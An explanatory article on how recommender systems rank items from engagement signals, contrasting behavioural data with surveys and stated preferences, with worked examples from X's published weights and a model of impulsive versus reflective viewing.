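# Measuring What Users Value from What They Do Online: Behaviour, Surveys and Value Alignment in Recommender Systems

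## How recommender systems learn from what users do

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts at the top of a Facebook or X feed, the next video on YouTube, the songs in a Spotify mix or the products on an online shop's front page. Search engines also select and order items, but they do so in response to a query. A recommender can work without one, which matters because people cannot search for news events they have not yet heard of, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*.

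Most large recommenders order items by predicting whether the user will click, watch, like or reply to each one. These recorded actions, together with time spent, are usually called engagement. Engagement is different from an item's value, meaning its worth to the person who sees it. Platforms learn from engagement because nobody can observe value directly. Since the first recommenders of the 1990s, researchers have used behavioural logs, surveys and experiments to study how well engagement indicates value.

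### How a feed gets its order

Most platforms keep the details of their ranking private, but X, then called Twitter, published much of its code in March 2023 and has released newer versions since. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the 2023 code was an engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use, so it can serve as an example here.

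A recommender system starts with everything the platform could show, minus what its moderation filters have removed. That pool is far too large to examine closely, so a fast and fairly crude step first gathers a set of candidates. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, put the typical number at about 500. Google, in its developer material, describes YouTube narrowing billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and arrived at about 1,700 candidates, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from about 35 other sources.

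A larger model then estimates, for each candidate post, the probability that the user, if shown it now, would take each action the platform tracks. Engineers train the model on records of past engagement. Each record includes the user, the post, the hour of the day and what the user did, such as whether they liked the post. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit these records as closely as possible, and accuracy is the only aim at this step. The records cover only posts that an earlier version of the system selected. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe X's 2023 model as a neural network with several thousand inputs covering the user, the author, the post and the history of engagement. The 2025 model that Bekavac and Mayer examined produces 15 probabilities for each post.

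Fifteen probabilities do not yet put posts in order. For that the system needs a single number per post, and it gets one by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a repost × probability of a repost) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The system then ranks the candidates by score, highest first. Some weights can be negative. On Instagram, for instance, a post ranks lower if the user is likely to press "See Fewer Posts Like This". Platforms also add terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for news that is probably low-quality, which is why Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. "Optimising for engagement" means that the main terms in this sum are predictions of engagement.

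After scoring posts, recommender systems make a few adjustments. By default, X's 2025 code reduces a post's score to 75% if the user does not follow the account, and reduces a reply's score by the same proportion. A reply from an account the user does not follow gets both reductions and keeps about 56% of its score. In its Explore view, Instagram penalises successive posts by the same author to prevent one account from filling the screen.

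### What the weights decide

Suppose the system has two posts to rank. Post A is a local charity's announcement that it has reached its fundraising target. Post B is a stranger's sneering remark about the user's home town. The probabilities in the table are made up, but the weights come from X. Li and Gao give 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply in the 2023 system, and report that X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. The example keeps the like and repost weights at their 2023 values.

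| | Probability of a like | Probability of a repost | Probability of a reply | Score with a reply at 13.5 | Score with a reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (charity) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.435 | 0.350 |
| Post B (sneer) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.505 | 0.250 |

With the older reply weight of 13.5, post A scores 0.5 × 0.40 + 1.0 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.435. Post B scores 0.505, with 0.10 from likes and reposts and 0.405 from replies, so it ranks first. With a reply weight of 5.0, post A, the charity post, ranks first by 0.35 to 0.25. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 10.

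The two columns describe the same user, with the same habits and the same predicted reactions. They differ only in how much a reply counts relative to a like. A reply used to count as much as 27 likes and now counts as much as 10. Li and Gao also distinguish predicting reactions from weighting them. Engineers can check predictions against what users go on to do, but how much each reaction should count is, in their words, "a judgment made by the platform". No amount of data about who replied to what can settle whether a reply should have a weight of 13.5 or 5.

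A pair of posts chosen to rank close together is weak evidence of how much new weights would change a whole feed. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 system, ran it on a collection of posts about the 2024 American election, and then swapped in the 2026 weights. The order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the old and new orderings, where 1 would mean identical. They also tried 2,083 sets of weights, and about seven in ten kept the correlation with the published order at 0.95 or above. So the weights can reshape a feed, but it may take a larger change than X made this year.

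Some of the published weights are odd. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report in the Russian trade press, found that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, each predicted second of viewing time adds 0.004, so 125 seconds would match a like that was certain to happen. The reasoning behind the link weight may be that a person who copies a link means to send it to somebody, but that is still a guess about what the action means.

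Platforms set their weights in several ways. Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube favours watch time, Facebook personalises the weights to each user, and Instagram's Explore team revises them when the interface changes, because a bigger like button collects more likes and each one then means less. Google and LinkedIn have let an algorithm choose the weights that do best on one overall measure, such as retention (whether users keep coming back). Researchers have also proposed replacing hand-set weights with a statistical model of how each action relates to value.

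A platform can compare two sets of weights by running an A/B test. It assigns users at random to two groups, ranks each group's feed with a different set of weights, and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the weights. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's code allows the production weights to differ between such groups, so two people who open the app at the same moment may get feeds that weight replies differently.

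A platform running an A/B test still has to choose what to compare. If it picks the weights that bring more users back next month, it no longer has to judge the weights directly, but it has to judge whether retention is the right measure. Retention is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and so are clicks, purchases and minutes watched. Konstan and Terveen (2021), in *Human-centered recommender systems*, retell a joke about proxies by the late John Riedl, one of the pioneers of the field. He used to say that he could build a supermarket recommender with a superb purchase rate, and that it would be a printed sign reading "buy bananas and bread". Shoppers buy those things anyway, so the sign would score very well while helping almost nobody.

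### From ratings to clicks

The first recommender systems relied on users to rate items. GroupLens, a system for the Usenet discussion groups of the 1990s, let readers rate articles from 1 to 5 and used other readers' ratings to predict how much someone would like an article they had not opened. Ringo, which recommended music, gave each new user a list of 125 artists to rate on a seven-point scale. The Bellcore Video Recommender e-mailed users a list of 500 videos to rate.

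Ratings of this kind are explicit feedback, meaning judgements that users give on purpose. Survey answers and clicks on a "see less often" button are also explicit feedback. The early ratings were reasonably steady. When the Bellcore researchers compared ratings that the same people gave six weeks apart, the correlation was 0.83. The researchers treated that figure as a rough ceiling on how well any system could predict ratings, since a system is unlikely to predict people's ratings better than their own earlier ratings do.

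Implicit feedback is evidence of preference that people give unintentionally through ordinary use of a system, such as clicks and viewing time. The idea is nearly as old as asking users for ratings. The GroupLens project found that the time people spent reading an article was a good substitute for their rating of it. Konstan, who worked on GroupLens, and Terveen trace that finding to work by Morita and Shinoda in 1994.

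Commercial systems now learn mainly from implicit feedback, most obviously because there is more of it. Someone who sees forty posts may rate none of them, but the platform can still record whether she opened, skipped or lingered on each one. A platform with a large catalogue also needs evidence about millions of items and about new users, and ratings are scarce for both.

Rating also takes effort, and the person who makes the effort gets only part of the benefit. The GroupLens designers had already worried that readers would wait for others to rate and then use those ratings without contributing their own. A click takes no extra effort, because the user was going to make it anyway, and the platform only has to store it.

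The third reason is that the buyers of these systems wanted to predict business results. In the late 1990s, several research groups founded companies and sold recommenders to retailers such as Amazon and Best Buy. Konstan and Terveen write that these customers might begin by looking at the accuracy of predicted ratings, but in the end they wanted a business measure: the share of people who click, the share who buy, or the extra sales that a recommendation brings in. Past clicks are more natural data than star ratings for forecasting clicks.

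Likes are hard to classify as explicit or implicit feedback. Thorburn and colleagues count likes, comments and shares as explicit, because users make them deliberately. But a like is also a small public gesture towards the author. People like a cousin's wedding photographs out of courtesy, which doesn't mean they want to see more wedding photographs. By contrast, when people rate an item out of five stars, they are answering a question about the item.

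Economists have an older pair of terms that doesn't map exactly onto this one. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice, assuming that people choose what they want. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. If a man says he wants to read more foreign news but opens the football results every morning, his stated preference is for foreign news and his revealed preference is for football. The terms describe the disagreement but don't settle which preference the feed should follow. A system that learns only from clicks and viewing time in effect follows the revealed preference. Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen called this practice behaviourism in a 2016 critique.

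### Where an action can mislead

The user who sees the sneering remark about her home town might be furious and write two paragraphs telling the stranger he is wrong. The platform logs this as a reply, which has by far the highest of the three weights in the table, and the model will then predict a higher chance that she replies to similar posts. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein says that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a wish for more. She may well want more, since some people enjoy an argument, but the platform can't tell that from the reply alone.

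A click can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a headline reports that a well-loved actor has left a long-running series but withholds the name. A reader clicks, finds the name in the first line, and leaves after four seconds. The name was all he wanted, and the headline could have included it, but a system that counts only clicks records a success. A system that also measures viewing time has a better chance of distinguishing this click from a satisfying one, although a satisfied reader may also need only four seconds to check a football score.

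Long viewing times are harder to interpret than short ones. Someone might open a video app at eleven at night to watch one clip, watch for forty minutes without giving any feedback, and go to bed late and annoyed with himself. The log would record forty minutes of viewing, the same as if he had watched a documentary he was glad to have seen.

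## The case against relying on behaviour alone

Netflix has the same difficulty with the man who watches until late and goes to bed annoyed with himself. Its key measure was whether people watched films, and Netflix couldn't use it to distinguish a subscriber who gets something out of the service from one who is addicted to it. Neil Hunt, then its chief product officer, raised this problem in a 2014 keynote at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems. The published abstract of his talk, *Quantifying the Value of Better Recommendations*, doesn't mention addiction. The example comes from *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016), which uses it in a general case against learning only from what users do.

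Critics see behaviourism in three habits. Developers prefer implicit feedback to ratings. They judge a new version by A/B tests that count user activity, and seldom by surveys or by studying how people experience the service. And when users say one thing and do another, developers ignore what the users say.

Ekstrand and Willemsen argue that behavioural data is useful but not enough on its own. They call it "a valuable source of input", agree that it predicts future behaviour very well, and welcome A/B tests as an improvement on designers' hunches. Their four-page paper reports no new experiment, so its case depends on its reasoning and the studies it cites.

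### The values in a metric

One of their two arguments would hold even if listening to users didn't improve recommendations. It starts from reciprocity, an idea they take from Ursula Franklin, a Canadian physicist who wrote about technology and society. Reciprocity is the give-and-take of people talking face to face as equals. People in a conversation can object, explain or ask for something else, but someone whose feed learns only from clicks can only accept or ignore what it offers.

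Ekstrand and Willemsen also say that choosing a metric, such as sales or click-through rate (the share of recommendations that people click), always embeds values. For them, the important questions are whose values these are and whether anyone has stated them openly enough for others to dispute them. Until X published its code, for example, users couldn't argue about how much weight a reply should get, because they didn't know how much it got.

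Their own example is also from Twitter, which had recently begun to replace its newest-first timeline with one ranked by an algorithm. Many of the complaints were that the company did not understand how people used the service. Ekstrand and Willemsen ask, without answering, whether users would have taken the change better if they had felt heard. The episode can't settle this, since vocal users may not be typical. But the argument doesn't depend on whether the complainers were right about the timeline, only on the premise that people should have some say in a system they use every day.

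### What the log leaves out

The practical argument is that behaviour alone leaves out information a recommender needs. People may watch a programme because nothing better is on offer. A change that raises clicks this week may leave users less satisfied in a year.

Willemsen gave an example in a 2024 interview on the podcast Recsperts. Around 2010, he and his colleagues tested a video recommender by giving some people real recommendations and others a random selection. The people with real recommendations clicked less and spent less time on the system, so the team worried that the recommender was failing. But they also said they liked their recommendations more, and clicks were negatively correlated with satisfaction. The people with random lists had been clicking around looking for something worth watching.

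Without the survey, the team might have drawn the wrong conclusion from the clicks. But people with real recommendations were also more likely to watch a video from beginning to end. That measure would have led the team to the right conclusion, so part of the problem was the choice of clicks, although the team learned from the survey which measure to trust.

A user's wish to change is harder to find in behaviour logs. Willemsen's example is a man who eats a lot of hamburgers and wants to live more healthily. A recommender that learns from his past orders will offer him more hamburgers, however many kinds of behaviour it records, because his history doesn't include the healthier meals he would like to eat. Ekstrand and Willemsen list other tasks where past behaviour seems insufficient, such as developing a new taste in music, using less energy, and clearing a social feed of "hate-reads", the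 posts that people read because they dislike them.

### When people say one thing and do another

Ekstrand and Willemsen offer two interpretations of users like the man who says he wants more foreign news but opens the football results every morning.

He may not understand his own desires. Perhaps he likes to think of himself as someone who follows world affairs, but football is what he enjoys. They accept that, in that case, the recommender can serve him well by ignoring what he says and learning from what he opens.

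A user may be dissatisfied with what they do online in the mornings and want to change it. A system that learns only from that behaviour will then reinforce the habit they want to break. To help them, it needs information about their goal as well as their habit.

The log and the stated wish are the same in both cases. The paper doesn't give a test for telling them apart, which is a serious gap because the two readings lead to opposite recommendations. It might help to ask the man a more pointed question, such as whether he would let the app hold back the football until he had read one foreign story. If he merely liked the idea of foreign news, he would probably say no.

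Other explanations are also possible. He may have given the answer he thought sounded best, or the foreign coverage in his feed may be dull. Ekstrand and Willemsen note that a lack of good alternatives can drive behaviour. If he lacked good alternatives, he understands his desires and has no habit to break, but he needs better foreign news.

### Where users could have a say

Ekstrand and Willemsen identify four points at which a recommender's developers could listen to users. The earliest is during design, when users can say what they want the application to help them do. People often can't describe what they need, but they can respond to ideas. On Recsperts, Willemsen added that people find it hard to state their goals in the abstract, but easier with a real product or a few recommendations in front of them. Their paper proposes users' wishes as a third source of guidance for designers,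 alongside expert judgement and behavioural data.

A service might also offer several recommendation algorithms, explain them, and let users switch between them or mix them. This is useful because the same person wants different things at different times. Willemsen says that his goal on Netflix is different when he is with friends and a few six-packs than when he is with his wife and a good bottle of wine. GroupLens, the research group behind the film site MovieLens, developed a simpler control. Its paper *Putting users in control of their recommendations* describes adding buttons for "more popular" and "less popular" films that changed the list immediately. Users reported that the adjusted lists were more helpful for finding something to watch.

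The third point is the ongoing supply of data, which includes ratings. Ekstrand and Willemsen also suggest lighter kinds of input, such as a "must read" flag for friends whose every post a user wants to see. They cite Buzzr, a news recommender that gave more useful recommendations when it drew on the feeds a user had subscribed to than on a wider pool. The Microsoft study *Who does not like dinosaurs* (2020) weighed the effort such input takes against what the system learns from it, and presented a case in which a better-designed set of opening questions led to more accurate recommendations. The effort required of users may therefore depend partly on how well designers ask for input.

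Finally, developers can ask users when they evaluate the system. An A/B test may show that people listened for less time, but often not why. According to Willemsen, Spotify had trouble judging Discover Weekly, its personalised playlist of new music, because some listeners played it for hours while others heard one song, went to the album and never came back to the list. Surveys and interviews revealed four or five patterns of use with different goals, so someone who left after one song may have found what they wanted.

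### An energy recommender that suggests the next step

The paper's most developed example of a recommender for people who want to change is a system that gives households advice on saving energy. It uses a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised for scoring tests. A Rasch scale places people and tasks on the same line, people by their ability and tasks by their difficulty. The probability that a household already takes a given measure depends only on the gap between the two:

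probability = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a household has an ability of 1, and that turning off the lights has a difficulty of −1, buying an efficient fridge 1 and installing solar panels 3. The formula then gives an 88% chance that the household turns off the lights, 50% that it has bought the fridge and 12% that it has the panels. In practice the researchers work backwards, estimating difficulty from how many people take each measure and a household's ability from the measures it already takes. The system can then suggest something the household doesn't yet do but could plausibly manage, which in this case might be the fridge.

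The energy recommender uses past actions to work out where a person stands on the way to a goal, whereas an ordinary recommender uses them to predict what the person will do anyway. Ekstrand and Willemsen connect this with a five-stage model from the psychology of behaviour change: precontemplation, contemplation, preparation, action and maintenance. Someone who hasn't yet thought about changing may need information, and someone preparing to change may need a plan. When someone is keeping up a new habit, the system should avoid suggestions that might tempt them back to the old one.

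The evidence for the energy recommender is mixed. *Beyond "one-size-fits-all" platforms* reports that the researchers built a scale of 79 energy-saving measures from the answers of 263 people. In an online experiment with 196 users, Starke, Willemsen and Snijders (2015), in *Saving energy in 1-D*, found that people preferred measures that fitted their position on the scale to measures that fitted their attitude to conservation. But Oonk, Starke and Willemsen (2025), in *Goal setting and signposting in a Rasch-based recommender system*, write that earlier systems of this kind gave users a good experience without raising savings overall, even when the designers added persuasive nudges. Those earlier systems therefore fell short of the approach's aim, which is to help people do what they want to do.

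The example is also weaker evidence for asking users what they want than it may seem. On Recsperts, Willemsen explained that most people say yes if you ask whether they want to save energy, so it may be better to look at what they do. The system exists to give energy advice, so it assumes that users want to save energy and relies on behaviour for nearly everything else.

### The defence of implicit signals

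The main opponent Ekstrand and Willemsen name is Xavier Amatriain, who led the teams that developed Netflix's recommendation engine, according to the RecSys conference programme. Drawing on his experience at Netflix and elsewhere, he argued that implicit signals are "almost always" better than explicit ones. Ekstrand and Willemsen largely concede the point for films, music and shopping, and say they want to explore the cases outside "almost always".

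Netflix's experience explains why someone in his position would think so. When it posted DVDs to subscribers, Netflix relied heavily on star ratings, partly because a rating was the main sign that someone had watched the disc. Streaming gave it records of what people watched, when, on which device, and which recommendations they passed over. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, write that Netflix learned much better ways from these records to help people find something to watch than picking videos with a high predicted rating. They also found that customers ask for as much choice as possible and comprehensive search tools, but that a few compelling choices, simply presented, work better. In one test, Netflix compared two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. The list without the original British series won, although people tend to think the list that includes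 it is better.

In these cases, people seem not to know what they want, and Ekstrand and Willemsen agree that behaviour is then the better guide. But "work better" here means that members watched more or kept their subscriptions longer. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt defend those measures by arguing that members can cancel easily at any time, so maximising revenue is "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value that members get. This defence is stronger than one based on clicks, because it rests on people's willingness to keep paying, and Netflix's tests typically run for two to six months. It still doesn't deal with the example Hunt had raised a year earlier, because a subscriber who can't stop watching also keeps paying.

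Explicit answers have faults too. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that people may not report their preferences honestly, and that the wording of a question can sway them. Preferences are also unstable, which was the subject of Willemsen's doctoral thesis. People may favour A when choosing between two options, yet favour B when asked essentially the same question in another form. Survey error is a reason to ask carefully and check the answers against other evidence, but not a reason to think that clicks are easier to interpret.

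The podcast's host asked Willemsen why an online grocer should listen to its customers' wish to eat better if it makes more money on unhealthy food and the customers who buy it stay just as long. Willemsen replied that people who feel they are living unhealthily will at some point feel bad about it and might stop using the service. That is possible, but he offered no evidence for it, and the host had already assumed that these customers stay. In a case like this, listening to users may not be profitable, so the argument for it has to rest on respect for them.

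### Who decides what users should want

Ekstrand and Willemsen say in their abstract that a recommender for behaviour change must predict what users "should choose or do in the future". An objection to deciding what users should do appears in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018), in a fictional dialogue at a technology company. Randy, a libertarian executive, says that if people spend every spare second on cat videos, the company should show them more, and that they will stop watching if they get tired of them. Nichola, the company's ethicist, would rather steer them towards poetry, at least if they wish they read more of it. Randy finds this patronising. He admits that people may be conflicted, but asks who the company is to decide which of their desires should win.

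Ekstrand and Willemsen can answer that the goal comes from the user. This works well for a household that has signed up for energy advice, but less well for a general video app, where most people have never stated a goal and the designers would have to guess one. Even a stated goal doesn't fully settle the matter, since the man who wanted an early night also pressed play at eleven. Harald, the user researcher in the dialogue, says that people identify with their slow, reflective side, but their fast, impulsive side usually determines what they do. Other researchers have since turned this idea into formal models.

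One difficulty with Randy's position is that the company can't avoid influencing people when it ranks on engagement. Something has to come first in the feed, and whatever comes first affects what people watch. His assurance that people will stop when they have had enough also assumes that stopping is easy, which Hunt's example puts in doubt. When pressed on addiction, even Randy, the libertarian, proposes a survey that would occasionally ask users to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to be doing.

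Harald would ask people to look back over their activities and would minimise regret. Nichola replies that regret is a poor guide, because someone who regrets how they spent their time might have regretted the alternative more. She would draw on the experience of older users, or on a philosophy or religion that each user picks.

Lyngs and colleagues think that every metric contains assumptions about the good life and that few arguments for any one metric are decisive, but they regard equating what people want with clicks or time spent as clearly worse than the alternatives. They propose letting users choose how the system infers their preferences, which extends Ekstrand and Willemsen's idea of letting users choose the algorithm. That would answer much of Randy's complaint for people who make the choice, but the company would still have to pick a default for the many who never open the settings.

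## Why longer sessions can mean happier or unhappier users

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) turn Harald's two sides of a person, one reflective and one impulsive, into a mathematical model. They imagine a company that wants only to make its users happy. It can't observe happiness, so it measures how long people stay and looks for content that makes them stay longer. They use the model to work out when this helps users and when it harms them.

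Kleinberg and colleagues compare the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. The host's good intentions matter here because much of the public argument about platforms is about intent. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that the March 2026 decision in K.G.M. v. Meta held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform could harm its users without deliberately making itself addictive, by misreading what they do.

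### How a session unfolds

Suppose a woman scrolls through a feed of short videos. Her reflective side, which the model calls system 2, looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Her impulsive side, system 1, reacts only to the video in front of her. If that video appeals to system 1, she automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 regains control and decides whether to leave.

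Four numbers describe her situation:

- v, the value of an average video to system 2 while she is still interested
- W, the outside value, meaning what she could have gained from something else, such as sleep, in the time one video takes
- q, the span, which is the probability after each video that she is still interested in another
- p, the "moreishness", which is the probability that a video appeals to system 1 and so carries her into the next one

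At first she is interested. She watches one video for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which makes 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Each gives her v and takes away W, so their average total value is (v − W)/(1 − q). System 1 makes no difference yet, because she would have stayed anyway.

Then she has had enough, but she can't necessarily leave. With probability p, the last video she wanted pulls her into one more. With probability p² she watches at least two more, and the sum p + p² + p³ + … comes to p/(1 − p). These extra videos are worth nothing to system 2, and each still costs her W. Adding the two parts of the session gives:

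expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means the session's value to the user's system 2, minus the value of what she could have done instead. System 2 estimates this before she opens the app. If the estimate is negative, she doesn't open it, so session length and utility are both zero.

### Two feeds with the same average session

Take a feed with v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. She watches five videos on average, wants all of them, and gains 0.5 from each, so her utility is 2.5. The company can now either find videos that hold her interest for longer, raising q to 13/15, or find videos that are harder to stop watching, raising p to 5/7.

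| Feed | q | p | Average length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Satisfying | 13/15 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 5/7 | 7.5 | 0 |

Both changes lengthen the average session by half. On the satisfying feed, she wants all 7.5 videos, and her utility rises by half. On the moreish feed, she wants five and watches another 2.5 because she can't stop. Those extra 2.5 videos cancel out everything she gained from the first five. A company that measures only average session length can't tell the two feeds apart.

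With more detailed logs it could do somewhat better. By the same formulas, about 13% of sessions on the satisfying feed end after one video, compared with 6% on the moreish feed. But even detailed logs of session length couldn't separate some pairs of feeds, because swapping p and q leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged. If v is 2.5, for example, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 5/7 gives her a utility of 5, while a feed with those values swapped gives her 1.25.

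### Why the search for engagement ends at zero

The company would reach the moreish feed in small steps, running an A/B test at each one. The table shows these steps as p rises and q stays at 0.8. In the third column, the value of a video, v, stays at 1.5. In the last column, moreish videos are also better, so v rises with p (v = 1.5 + 0.8p).

| p | Average length if she visits | Utility, v fixed | Utility, v rising with p |
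|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 5/7 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 8 | stays away | 2.5 |
| 0.856 | 10.9 | stays away | 0 |

When v is fixed, every increase in p up to 5/7 makes sessions longer and the user worse off. As long as her utility is above zero, the company can make the feed a little more moreish without losing her, so sessions are longest when her utility reaches zero. If p rises any further, she quits altogether. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the session-length figures. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce that they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users.

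This weakens Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's defence of Netflix's measures, which was that members can cancel at any time. Users in the model can also leave whenever they like, and they do so once a visit has negative utility for them. This stops their utility from falling below zero, but it can still fall to zero.

The last column is probably closer to ordinary experience, since a video that is hard to stop watching is often also more fun. Engagement and utility rise together until p reaches 0.5, so the company is right to follow session length up to that point. Beyond it, sessions keep getting longer but the user's utility falls. At p = 0.75, sessions are 60% longer than on the original feed, and she is exactly as well off as she was at the start. If the company continues to the longest session it can get, her utility is again zero. How long engagement and utility rise together depends on how fast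 quality improves. If v rose by less than 0.2p, her utility would fall from the first step.

### The content manifold

A company can't set p, q and v directly, but it can choose content by features it observes, such as a video's topic, length or format, and each choice results in some combination of the three numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can achieve its content manifold. They compare some manifolds to junk food, where whatever keeps people eating is also bad for them, and others to salad, which people can safely eat as much of as they want.

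They prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, there are only two possible reasons. The content may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos when a single short video would have been enough. The long series does harm even if nobody loses control. If a company replaces the original feed with videos that have a span of 0.9 and a value of 1.2, the average session doubles to ten videos, but utility falls from 2.5 to 2.

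They also prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available when none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Amatriain, who defended implicit signals, and the critics of behaviourism could therefore both be right about different catalogues.

The number of choices on screen also matters. In an extension of the model, the user picks from a menu, like the suggested videos on YouTube with autoplay off. A longer menu is more likely to include something that suits system 2, but also more likely to include a thumbnail that tempts system 1 before she has compared the options. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of tempting her, at least one of five will do so 67% of the time. A company that chooses the menu size to maximize engagement will therefore tend to offer more options than are good for her. In some cases, though, a longer menu can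 make a wary user choosier, so that she watches less and benefits more.

### What a little extra data could show

A company needs other evidence to find out which kind of manifold it has, and surveys are the most direct source. Users answer far too few surveys for the answers to guide every ranking decision, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check the engagement data. The company can keep using session length for everyday decisions if changes that lengthen sessions also tend to raise reported satisfaction, but it should rely on session length less if satisfaction tends to fall.

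A company could also survey people straight after a session and compare short sessions with long ones. By the paper's formulas, a session of nine videos is worth 4.5 on the satisfying feed and about −0.4 on the moreish feed, so even a rough survey should tell the feeds apart. The trend is harder to interpret, because value on the moreish feed falls and then rises with session length. A session of one video is worth 0.5, one of nine is worth about −0.4, and one of twenty is worth about 1. People who stay for twenty videos have usually done so out of interest, because q is still higher than p on this feed. A company that surveyed only its longest sessions would conclude that the feed was fine, although the average session is worth zero.

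The company could ask more specifically how many videos people had meant to watch. On the moreish feed they would say five, on average, and the logs would show 7.5. The gap of 2.5 equals p/(1 − p), so the company could work out that p is 5/7. Researchers call this unwanted time regretful use. It helps measure moreishness, but a company shouldn't try to eliminate it, since people who never open the app have no regretful use. When quality rises with moreishness, as in the last column of the table, the user is best off at p = 0.5, where she watches one more video than she meant to.

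A company can find some of the evidence in its logs if it tracks who visits as well as how long they stay. People differ in their outside value, which is the value of what else they could be doing. Someone with an outside value of 1.1 would get 3 from the satisfying feed but −0.75 from the moreish one, so she would give up the moreish feed, while someone with an outside value of 0.9 would keep using it. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors or less frequent visits are therefore a sign that the feed is junk food.

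Changes to the interface can work as tests too. A reminder to take a break makes little difference to people who are still interested, but it gives those who are merely hooked a chance to leave. If many people leave at the reminder, the feed is probably moreish. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. These conclusions depend on assumptions about how reminders and autoplay affect people, which designers can't confirm from the data. Other researchers have since tried to use behaviour to estimate each of the two systems separately.

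### Popular films and niche films

A system that maximises engagement can serve users badly even when they have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a platform with such users. On each visit, a user picks the best of the recommended items or does something else. Most users prefer popular items and a minority prefer niche ones. The platform can't identify a user's group at first, but it can infer it from the user's choices.

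A made-up example shows the problem. A film service has 100 new users, 20 of whom love silent films, and can recommend two films to each user. Any popular film has a 90% chance of appealing to each user, and watching it is worth 2. A silent film has a 90% chance of appealing to each silent-film fan, for whom watching it is worth 20, and no chance of appealing to anyone else.

If the service recommends two popular films, 99 of the 100 users will watch something, and the total value is 198. If it recommends one popular film and one silent film, about 92 will watch something, and the total value is about 508. A service that counts views will choose the two popular films, because its log records a single view however much the user valued the film. This happens even though everyone who watches a popular film is pleased to have done so and nobody has lost control.

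Besbes and colleagues propose starting new users on a mix of popular and niche items. Anyone who picks the silent film reveals a taste for silent films, so the platform can recommend two of them next time and win back most of the views it gave up. The further ahead the platform looks, the closer this policy comes to the best possible result for engagement and utility at once. In the example, the gain depends heavily on how much more the fans value silent films, which a count of views doesn't measure.

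Recommendations can also distort the evidence by making items familiar, which raises engagement. In a simulation by Samsun Knight, described in PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring new research suggests*, one system treated high engagement as a sign of quality without accounting for the familiarity its own earlier recommendations had created. Knight argues that a platform can keep recommending a narrow set of familiar items in this way while better ones stay undiscovered, even though its predictions look excellent by the usual measures.

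### How well the assumptions hold

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, so the 2.5 unwanted videos on the moreish feed count as worthless even if she laughed at them. If each gave her 0.5 of pleasure, and that pleasure counted, the feed would be worth 1.25 to her instead of nothing. Whether system 2's preferences should take priority is a philosophical question, but an experiment suggests that many people favour them when given the chance.

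For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and gave some of them a tool for setting daily limits on their phone apps. Using the tool was optional, but 78% of those who had it set limits that constrained them and kept those limits until the end of the study. Among people given the tool, use of the study's six main apps and browsers fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. Combining these results with an economic model, Allcott and colleagues attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

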